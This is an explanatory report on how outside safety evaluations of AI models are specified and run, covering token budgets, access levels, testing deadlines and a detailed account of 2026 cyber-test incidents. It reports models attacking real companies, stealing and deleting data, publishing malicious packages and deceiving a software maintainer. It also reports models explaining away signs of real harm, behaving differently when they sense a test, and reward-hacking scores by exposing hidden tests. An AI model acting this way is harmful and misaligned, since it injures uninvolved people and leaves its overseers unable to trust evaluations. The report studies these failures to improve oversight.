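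Irregular has proposed choosing a token budget using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is tiny, because the model rarely succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget where it is lowest. This is a sensible way to find an economical budget, but it won't necessarily reveal the hardest thing a model can do. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

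### How many attempts?

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* attempts is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Cost at $50 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $50 |
| 10 | 40% | $500 |
| 100 | 99.4% | $5,000 |

An evaluator told only to "test whether the model can complete the attack" could choose any of these rows and still be following the instruction. An evaluator who gives the model one attempt will probably report that it can't complete the attack, while one who gives the same model a hundred attempts will almost certainly report that it can.

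A 5% success rate means one success per 20 attempts on average, so at $50 an attempt, each success costs about $1,000. Whether that is alarming depends on the attacker. A criminal gang could easily afford it for a valuable target, but a curious amateur might not bother.

The developer can use the same formula to decide how many attempts to require. If it wants a 95% chance of detecting an ability that works 5% of the time, the evaluator needs 59 attempts, which would cost $2,950. Ten attempts would have about a 60% chance of missing the ability.

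The $50 figure is realistic for some models. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token cyber range attempt cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A budget of $1,000 would pay for 11 attempts with Opus and about 840 with DeepSeek, so anyone setting a target in dollars needs to state the model and its price.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model always gets stuck at the same point, another hundred tries won't help. An average of 5% across 20 tasks, for example, could mean that the model solves one task every time and never solves the other 19. The evaluator should report results for each task separately so that readers can see whether this is the case.

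A usable instruction that combines these details might be: "Run each attack scenario 59 times with the agreed harness and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Count a success only if the model obtains the administrator's password data. Report the results for each scenario at 10, 30 and 100 million tokens." At UK AISI's Opus price, each scenario would cost up to about $5,000. If the developer decided this was too much, it could pay for fewer attempts, knowing what it would give up.

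### Briefing human testers

Instructions for human red-teamers are usually looser, because part of their job is to find problems that nobody thought to list. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI briefed these testers up to late 2024.

OpenAI's staff generally choose the first areas to test, since they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to be good at. They then look for testers with suitable backgrounds. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously, while misinformation and bias mattered more for DALL-E 3, an image generator. Depending on the project, OpenAI may also consider testers' languages, location, age, gender and education.

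Each area ideally comes with some opening questions. For cybersecurity, the questions are how someone could use the model for attack or defence, and where it would make the work faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise. OpenAI wants the testers to help shape the questions, so the brief can change as they learn more.

The next decision is which version of the model evaluators get. A version without safeguards can reveal the underlying risks early, but it may be awkward to use and less capable than the finished model, and later training can make the findings obsolete. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but it happens after the public already has access.

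Written instructions may describe the model and its safeguards, explain the testing interface, and list the priority risks. In exploratory work, testers often get open-ended instructions. In more structured work, OpenAI may specify the topics, the type of attacker, and the format for results. Testers usually record the prompt, the model's output, the type of problem, a risk rating, and their reasons for it.

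OpenAI then decides whether each example breaks an existing policy or requires a new one. If testers and the company disagree about what is acceptable, the company has the final say at this stage. OpenAI also turns some findings into automated tests. When testers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, OpenAI built further evaluations to study that ability.

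Far less has been published about work given to data-labelling firms or to individuals working alone. Ahmad and colleagues say that a data-labelling interface steers testers towards specific tasks and produces more structured data, whereas a ChatGPT-style interface encourages exploration. They also warn that thinking like an attacker and handling harmful material can cause psychological harm, and they call for fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. They give no pay rates. They also don't discuss labelling firms, so their account doesn't explain who would brief a firm's workers or how much of the developer's original purpose would reach them.

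### Should the developer write the guidance?

A developer that advises evaluators on how to test its model has a stake in the result, because a "Critical" rating could mean extra precautions or a delayed release. It could steer the evaluator towards areas where the model is weak or recommend a harness that makes the model look less capable. Even an honest developer may overlook a type of attack, and an evaluator who follows its advice closely will then overlook it too.

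Evaluators without guidance from the developer are likely to underestimate the model. A developer has had months to learn how its model works best, while an outsider may have a week. An evaluator who didn't know that GPT-5.5 hacks better with compaction, for example, could easily have reported a score that was too low. The International Network's guide advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps, which may mean that they have received a faulty version of the model.

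The reply is fairly convincing for tests of a model's strongest performance, provided that evaluators can go beyond the guidance. They can run both the developer's harness and their own, publish both scores, and treat the higher one as the better estimate once they have ruled out cheating. The reply is weaker for comparisons between companies, because OpenAI suggests its own Codex software as a possible shared harness, and Codex may suit OpenAI's models better than its competitors' models. Good elicitation advice also doesn't help if the developer has left an important risk out of the test. Publishing the detailed guidance would at least let outsiders look for such gaps.

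### Shared written standards

Evaluators can also use standards that don't come from a single developer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its co-authors include staff of METR and SecureBio, and 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies gave feedback.

The criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of results. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. On elicitation, a report can get half a point for listing its methods, but for full credit it must also give details such as the maximum number of tokens or amount of time, so a grader would quickly notice if the budget was missing.

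Another criterion calls for the report to state which scores would count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability, and whether the evaluator chose them before running the test. A client could include this in its instructions and agree with the evaluator, for example, that a score below 60% would be evidence that the model lacks the capability. Neither side could then change the threshold after seeing the result. McCaslin and colleagues also advise companies to have outside evaluators fill in the parts of the report that the evaluators know best, such as how they built the test.

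STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test can score well if the report describes it fully. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the company can show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body instead.

The 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes how to carry out an evaluation. Evaluators first write down why they are running the test and exactly what they want to measure. They then plan the procedure, try it on a few questions, and run small batches to catch bugs before paying for the full test. They should keep complete logs and record every change they make to the prompts, the model version, the settings and the exact version of the testing code. The Network also describes it as best practice to agree on the research approach before collecting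 data.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion article from Canada's innovation department (ISED), covers reporting and warns that small tests give imprecise scores. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not be better. A developer that wants to detect a four-point difference has to ask for a test with more questions.

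Neither STREAM nor the Network's guide fully covers the hacking test at the start of this section. STREAM's first version applies to chemical and biological question sets, although the paper describes extending it to cybersecurity as fairly easy. The Network's guide leaves out safeguard attacks and tests of AI agents, and refers evaluators to other documents for agent-specific problems such as configuring a sandbox.

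## What went wrong in the cyber tests of 2026?

During hacking tests in 2026, AI models attacked real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Most of the known cases happened in environments built by Irregular, where models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google could reach the internet although their developers thought they couldn't. A separate incident happened in a test where UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. The people involved knew roughly what each model was meant to attack, but nobody made sure that the machines and prompts matched those targets.

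### How Anthropic found the open connection

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI treats this breach as separate from the incidents at its outside evaluators, but the breach led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests.

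Anthropic began reading transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding runs in which Claude might have been online. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It told Irregular on July 27, began contacting the organisations that Claude had attacked, and published its findings on July 30. It had reviewed 141,006 runs and found attacks on real organisations in six. It had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the attack.

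All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in Irregular's environment. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, and it set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. In fact, the machines had a live connection. Three different models used it:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
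- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, expecting a fictional company to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security firm that automatically installs new packages to scan them, and Claude went on to get into more of that firm's infrastructure.
- In one run, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

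Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction that the connection was already open, so Claude didn't escape, unlike OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic's first search missed a case because the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for an independent review by METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

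The fault went undetected for about six months, from the earliest known attack in January until Anthropic noticed it on July 23. Anthropic says neither company knew about it during that time. It lists several precautions that could have revealed the fault sooner, including checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs during it.

### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

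Irregular contacted OpenAI on July 29. OpenAI describes a case very similar to Opus 4.7's, in which a model mistook a real website for the fictional target of the same name, exploited a basic weakness and operated the site with credentials it found. OpenAI's models, like Claude, were told that they had no internet access.

Meta confirmed its own incident on August 5. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann quotes an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems.

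Google didn't confirm its incidents until September 18. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular was running the test in which they occurred, too. In May, Gemini had got into the systems of three companies, one of which had the same name as the fictional target. It reached the other two by searching the web for that name and finding login details that someone had left in public. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, but only after it had gained access.

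Google had known about the breaches since late July. It felt that they didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Irregular has confirmed that all four developers' incidents came from the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

Adding up the victims in these disclosures doesn't give a reliable total. Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same real domain, so the company that owns it may appear in more than one developer's account.

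### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration?

In the same post, Anthropic gives two explanations for the open connection. It says the prompt was wrong "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and that a misconfiguration left the machines online without either company being aware of it.

In a misunderstanding, Irregular would have meant the environment to have internet access while Anthropic assumed it didn't. In a pure misconfiguration, both companies would have wanted an isolated environment, but somebody would have got a setting wrong. A clearer written requirement would fix a misunderstanding but might not prevent a wrong setting.

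Irregular's own account doesn't make clear how the models came to have internet access. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, the company says access "was unintentionally made available". It also says models attacked the real domain "because internet access was enabled in the environment". It argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings".

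In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), an unnamed source described something closer to a misunderstanding. The source said the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies "hadn't fully aligned" on procedures and safeguards. Each side therefore expected the tests to run differently. But OpenAI says the tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet", and Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that Gemini wasn't supposed to be able to get online.

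The companies disagree about other things as well:

| Point | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test scenarios involved | A different one in each of the three incidents disclosed in July | One |
| What the instructions said about targets | Nothing about which systems were in or out of scope | The target's name and its internal network addresses |
| What the incidents reveal about the models | In September: biased reasoning and recklessness | Nothing "particularly notable" about any specific model |

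The disagreement about instructions may be smaller than it looks, because a prompt can include the target's location without ruling out everything else. The number of scenarios is harder to reconcile. Irregular describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database, and its explanation centres on the clash of names. This accounts for Opus 4.7's attack, OpenAI's incident and at least one of Google's, but not for why Mythos 5 published a malicious package in response to a document about a different fictional company, or why the research model was scanning thousands of targets.

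One plausible explanation is that Irregular normally ran this type of test with some internet access, and nobody recorded clearly enough that these customers wanted it off. The Axios source later described the tests as "typically internet-enabled", which fits this explanation. The same fault also affected four developers, and one default setting in a shared environment is a more likely cause than four separate conversations going wrong in the same way. But no company has published the contract, the setup document or the messages about internet access, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic ever asked for an isolated environment in writing.

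### How much did Irregular explain?

Irregular says that an assessment involves at least thousands of simulations, usually on both the new model and an older one for comparison, and that customers typically get results in 48 to 72 hours. That is far shorter than the EU Code's 20 business days, although the two periods may not cover the same work.

The deadlines leave little time for checking. Anthropic says each run in its four incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If Irregular's other long simulations are similar, a single run could take up about half of the two-day turnaround. The attacks usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. Irregular doesn't blame the deadlines directly, but a customer that asks for results in two days also limits how carefully anyone can read the transcripts before it uses the results.

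Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is consistent with this, although Anthropic's total also includes runs outside Irregular's tests. Irregular runs many simulations, and at 5,000 per assessment, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about one attack on a real system for every two assessments. The figure counts only attacks, so the environment may also have failed the isolation requirement in thousands of runs where the model never looked outside it.

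Security experts were unimpressed with the report. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said it contained "a lot of marketing spin". Irregular did not say when the incidents happened or how many there were, and argued that they were "not materially separate incidents" because they shared an underlying cause. Woodward objected that several incidents can share one cause. He also pointed out that Irregular explained the name clash in three ways: human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the risk that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last of these.

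Most of this criticism seems fair. The first two explanations can both be true, since a person can overlook something because it is obscure, but a customer still can't tell from the report which check failed. However, The Record appears to be wrong that Irregular didn't state whether it had notified the affected third parties, since the report says they were notified.

In early August, Irregular declined to say whether any other customers were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. By its own later account, Irregular had already told all the relevant developers in late July. Its report then stated that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet said anything publicly. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, which would explain its silence but not its statement that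 every relevant customer had commented.

### UK AISI's test

UK AISI's incident began with its decision to connect the agents it was testing to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of an existing cyber range with a new one, in which seven models made a total of 122 runs. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

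In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

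AISI caught the problem much faster than Anthropic and Irregular had. The behaviour started on July 25. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. The team was using general security monitoring, and AISI says monitoring designed for the test could have caught the agents earlier. OpenAI, whose model took two of the actions, says it heard from AISI on August 3, the day before both organisations published their accounts.

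OpenAI says the prompt told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone. The prompt didn't explain how they could use the open internet. AISI's staff meant the connection for downloading tools and assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need a rule against deceiving strangers. Taken literally, the prompt's list of forbidden systems didn't cover the rest of the internet.

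Mistakes in some prompts made this worse. In some runs, the agent wrongly concluded from its instructions that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. AISI thinks tasks that seem almost impossible may push models towards more extreme methods. The faulty prompts can't fully explain this, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

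AISI also admits that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. A written requirement wouldn't necessarily have helped, because if AISI had put its policy in a contract a year earlier, the contract would probably have allowed internet access.

### Where the requirement was lost

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's models got online by accident in Irregular's environment, whereas AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The two failures therefore came at different points between the developer and the model.

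| Case | Developer to evaluator | Evaluator to test environment | Instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | Probably failed: Anthropic describes a misunderstanding | Failed: the machines were online | Failed: the prompt denied internet access and set no limits on targets |
| OpenAI and Irregular | Unclear: OpenAI mentions only a misconfiguration | Failed: the machines were online | Failed: the models had been told they were offline |
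| Meta and Irregular | Unclear | Failed: the machines were online | Not public |
| Google and Irregular | Unclear | Failed: the machines were online | Not public |
| UK AISI | No known failure, but no sign that developers had set rules for internet use | Worked as AISI intended | Failed: no rule on internet use, and some misleading prompts |

The middle column has the strongest evidence, because every company agrees that models in Irregular's environment could get online when they shouldn't have been able to. The first column depends mainly on Anthropic's use of the word "misunderstanding" and on one unnamed source.

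Anthropic's case also shows how splitting up the work can hide a mistake. Irregular built the environment, and Anthropic supplied a prompt describing it. Irregular could have spotted the error by reading the prompt, and Anthropic could have spotted it by trying to load a public website from one of the machines. Apparently, neither did so before the tests. A single team responsible for both the prompt and the network settings might have noticed that they didn't match.

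AISI controlled both its prompt and its environment and still had an incident, so putting one organisation in charge isn't enough to prevent one. Its staff knew the connection was open and had an idea of what use was acceptable, but they hadn't written that into an instruction or set the network to block everything else. OpenAI has since said it will review how it agrees on scope with evaluators and how it handles requests for internet access, which suggests it hadn't settled these points firmly enough before.

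### How much was the models' own doing?

A person who found a real company's customer records during an exercise would be expected to stop, whatever the instructions said. In July, Anthropic largely excused its models for not stopping. It called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, on the grounds that Claude had believed it was in a simulation.

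In September, Anthropic changed its mind and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. In its alignment assessment, Anthropic identifies two kinds of misconduct: biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness, in which they kept working on the task even when this could cause harm.

The main evidence comes from resampling, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a point in the original transcript, changed the information available to it, and checked whether it acted differently. The results varied a lot between models.

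Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. So a sentence in the original prompt stating which systems were in scope might well have prevented the worst of the damage.

Mythos 5 was less responsive to evidence that the environment was real. As Anthropic made this clearer, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had sometimes responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work either way. A misleading prompt doesn't easily explain this, because the difference would have mattered to a model trying to avoid harming real people.

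Another of Anthropic's tests is weaker evidence. The company showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic takes this as a sign of bias in the original run. But if the missing context included the prompt, the fresh copies also lacked the false instruction that they were in a simulation, and some of the difference may come from the original run's reliance on that instruction.

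In July, the internal research model looked like the good example because it stopped its attack on its own. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases. It had also investigated at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Anthropic now says the model may have stopped by luck.

UK AISI's results also suggest that the choice of model mattered. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The comparison is imperfect because some prompts were faulty and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so one bad run could make another more likely. Even so, the setup probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

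Isolation alone would have prevented the Irregular incidents. Anthropic believes that none of its four would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended, however badly the models reasoned. The models' conduct explains why an open connection led to stolen data in some runs and to nothing in most others. In the AISI test, the connection was deliberate, and the agents' conduct was more to blame because they had a legitimate use for the internet and some of them used it to deceive people.

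Newer models seem to behave better, but not well enough to make up for a bad test setup. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do the same to a real company.

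## Why do evaluations fall short even when the instructions are clear?

An evaluator can know exactly what a developer wants and still be unable to deliver it. The evaluator may not get enough time or access, or may receive a different version of the model from the one the public gets. The results can also be unreliable if the model cheats or recognises that it is being tested.

### Too little time

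Outside evaluators usually get between a few days and three weeks with a new model before its release. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, including these:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
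| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
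| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, including a weekend |

These figures call for some caution. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. Many models are missing because nobody disclosed how long their tests took. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) confirms the GPT-5.5 dates, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also reports less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other rows rely on miclchen's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days.

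Only the GPT-5 evaluation comes close to the 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before the release, but it shared preliminary results on August 1, before that period ended.

A week is long enough to run tests that already exist, as SecureBio did with its question sets, and it can be long enough to find a serious weakness. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop the attack that got through GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. But a short test is much worse at showing that a weakness doesn't exist. If the experts had found nothing after a week, nobody could have been confident that they would find nothing in a second week.

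Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build a harness for the model or repeat failed runs. The short deadline matters most when a model can do something its predecessors couldn't, because nobody will have designed the existing tests to measure that ability.

Studies with human participants take even longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It ran these trials and the expert red-teaming on an earlier snapshot of the model because they took too long to fit between the final checkpoint and the release. An outside evaluator who starts in the last week before release would not have time for this work either.

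Longer tests can, however, delay a release, and the developer needs staff to support them. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the results apply to an outdated version.

### Too little access

SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 show how limited access can weaken a conclusion. OpenAI turned off its biology filters for SecureBio, but the model itself still refused many requests in ABLE, a test of how well it carries out biology tasks as an agent. After correcting for these refusals, SecureBio found that the model performed about as well as models already on the market, but the refusals were too frequent for SecureBio to analyse the results properly. OpenAI gave UK AISI and US CAISI a checkpoint that refused less often.

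Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make requests for access more precise. Each level includes everything in the one above it in this table:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it lets an evaluator conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, and the option to turn filters off | The system prompt, broad topics in the training data, a description of the safeguards, and the developer's statements about its own tests | Whether basic testing reveals obvious dangers or weaknesses |
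| Grey-box | Fine-tuning, the probability of each output token, sampling settings and the filters' responses | The developer's test methods, and the settings and tools of the finished product | A more reliable estimate of the model's strongest performance, including abilities that ordinary prompts miss |
| White-box | Full access to the model's internal calculations and filters, and more control over fine-tuning | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and the filters' thresholds | Whether the model has hidden abilities or aims, and whether the developer's own results hold up |

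Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. An evaluator with black-box access may have to ask the question hundreds of times to measure that rate. With grey-box access, the middle level, the evaluator can read the token probability directly. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own data, can bring out abilities that the evaluator would never find with prompts.

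All three levels assume at least 20 business days, so most of the evaluations in the table of testing periods would be too short to meet even the lowest level. More access only partly makes up for less time. Token probabilities can make some repeated runs unnecessary, but a large file of internal test reports is of little use to an evaluator who has a week to read it and run the tests.

#### Apollo's case for deeper access

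Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that black-box tests for deception are losing their value because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A deceptive model that recognises a test can behave well until it is released.

Apollo's best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't include.

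Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases. The model mentioned this awareness in 0.8% of cases.

Apollo wants evaluators to have access to, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and internal activations. If the developer itself uses "steerable" versions, in which a tester can suppress the model's sense of being tested, Apollo wants evaluators to have those too. It also wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo uses "white-box" more loosely than Charnock and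 colleagues, who count fine-tuning and some access to activations as grey-box. A request for "white-box access" could therefore easily be misunderstood, and listing the tools is safer.

Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from these changes, but much of its evidence comes from Anthropic. That evidence is mixed, though Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume a model's awareness of being tested materially affects every black-box result. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal sense of being tested, the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions in one set of automated tests. In separate tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero. Scores on two biology tasks didn't change significantly.

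Steering didn't fully solve the problem either. In the blackmail test, it nearly eliminated Opus 4.6's written remarks about being tested, but Anthropic still found fairly high rates of unspoken awareness of the test. Deeper access would help evaluators measure how much a model's suspicion affects a result, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model believes the situation is real.

#### Why developers limit access

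Developers have real security reasons to withhold some of this. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that deeper access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model or steal its weights. An evaluator who knows exactly how the safety filters work has information that criminals would want. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for an attack, and an honest one that works for several developers could accidentally pass trade secrets between them. Setting up protections against these risks takes staff time.

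Charnock and colleagues think existing protections can deal with most of these risks. The model can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators use it through a controlled interface, and evaluators can do the most sensitive work on site. Accounts can expire automatically and record what each person does. They consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" for developers today, though some tools for sharing more without exposing secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use.

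The security argument is weakest for the chain of thought, which OpenAI already shares with METR and Apollo when they need it. But UK AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating by AI models.

### A model that keeps changing

After UK AISI found an attack on GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards. OpenAI reports that UK AISI couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked, because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model on April 23, 2026.

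If the requirement was to have an independent institute attack the safeguards before release, OpenAI met it. But such a requirement is usually meant to find out whether the released safeguards can withstand an expert. UK AISI's test had shown that an earlier version couldn't, but UK AISI couldn't answer the question for the released version.

OpenAI also had evidence from outside red-teamers it had hired, and it says the final version blocked every verified, high-severity hacking jailbreak from their campaigns. OpenAI doesn't say whether those jailbreaks included UK AISI's attack, and a system that blocks known attacks may still fail against a new one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It acknowledged that OpenAI had further protections, such as monitoring users and banning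 accounts, so a successful jailbreak wouldn't necessarily lead to harm.

Smaller differences between the tested and released models are common. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 checkpoints differed slightly from the final model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* describes the versions Apollo has tested as "near-final" or "representative", and the Claude Opus 4 version as an "early" snapshot. Apollo found more strategic deception in that snapshot than in any other model it had studied. This was a useful warning for Anthropic during development, but it didn't show how the finished model would behave.

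One way to bridge the gap is to run slow tests on an early version and quick tests on both versions. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6. It ran its uplift trials on an early snapshot and concluded from automated tests that the snapshot's dangerous abilities were comparable to the released model's. This approach is sensible, but it works only if the quick tests are hard enough to detect a difference. Anthropic assesses two levels of risk from biological and other weapons, and it says its automated tests for the more advanced level are now largely saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to rule much out. If the comparison relied on those tests, the two versions could have looked equally capable when one was better.

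Later snapshots of a model can also do worse than earlier ones on particular tasks. Anthropic looked at about 200 dangerous-capability tasks and found eight where this clearly happened. In three of them, the later snapshots refused more often. For two others, Anthropic had no clear explanation but suspected harmless variation.

### Scores distorted by cheating

Even with the right model and enough time, an evaluator may get a score that doesn't measure the intended ability. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model's results initially suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test to get credit without doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

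GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to correct for. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts:

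| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes the data for several long tasks, which are already scarce. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

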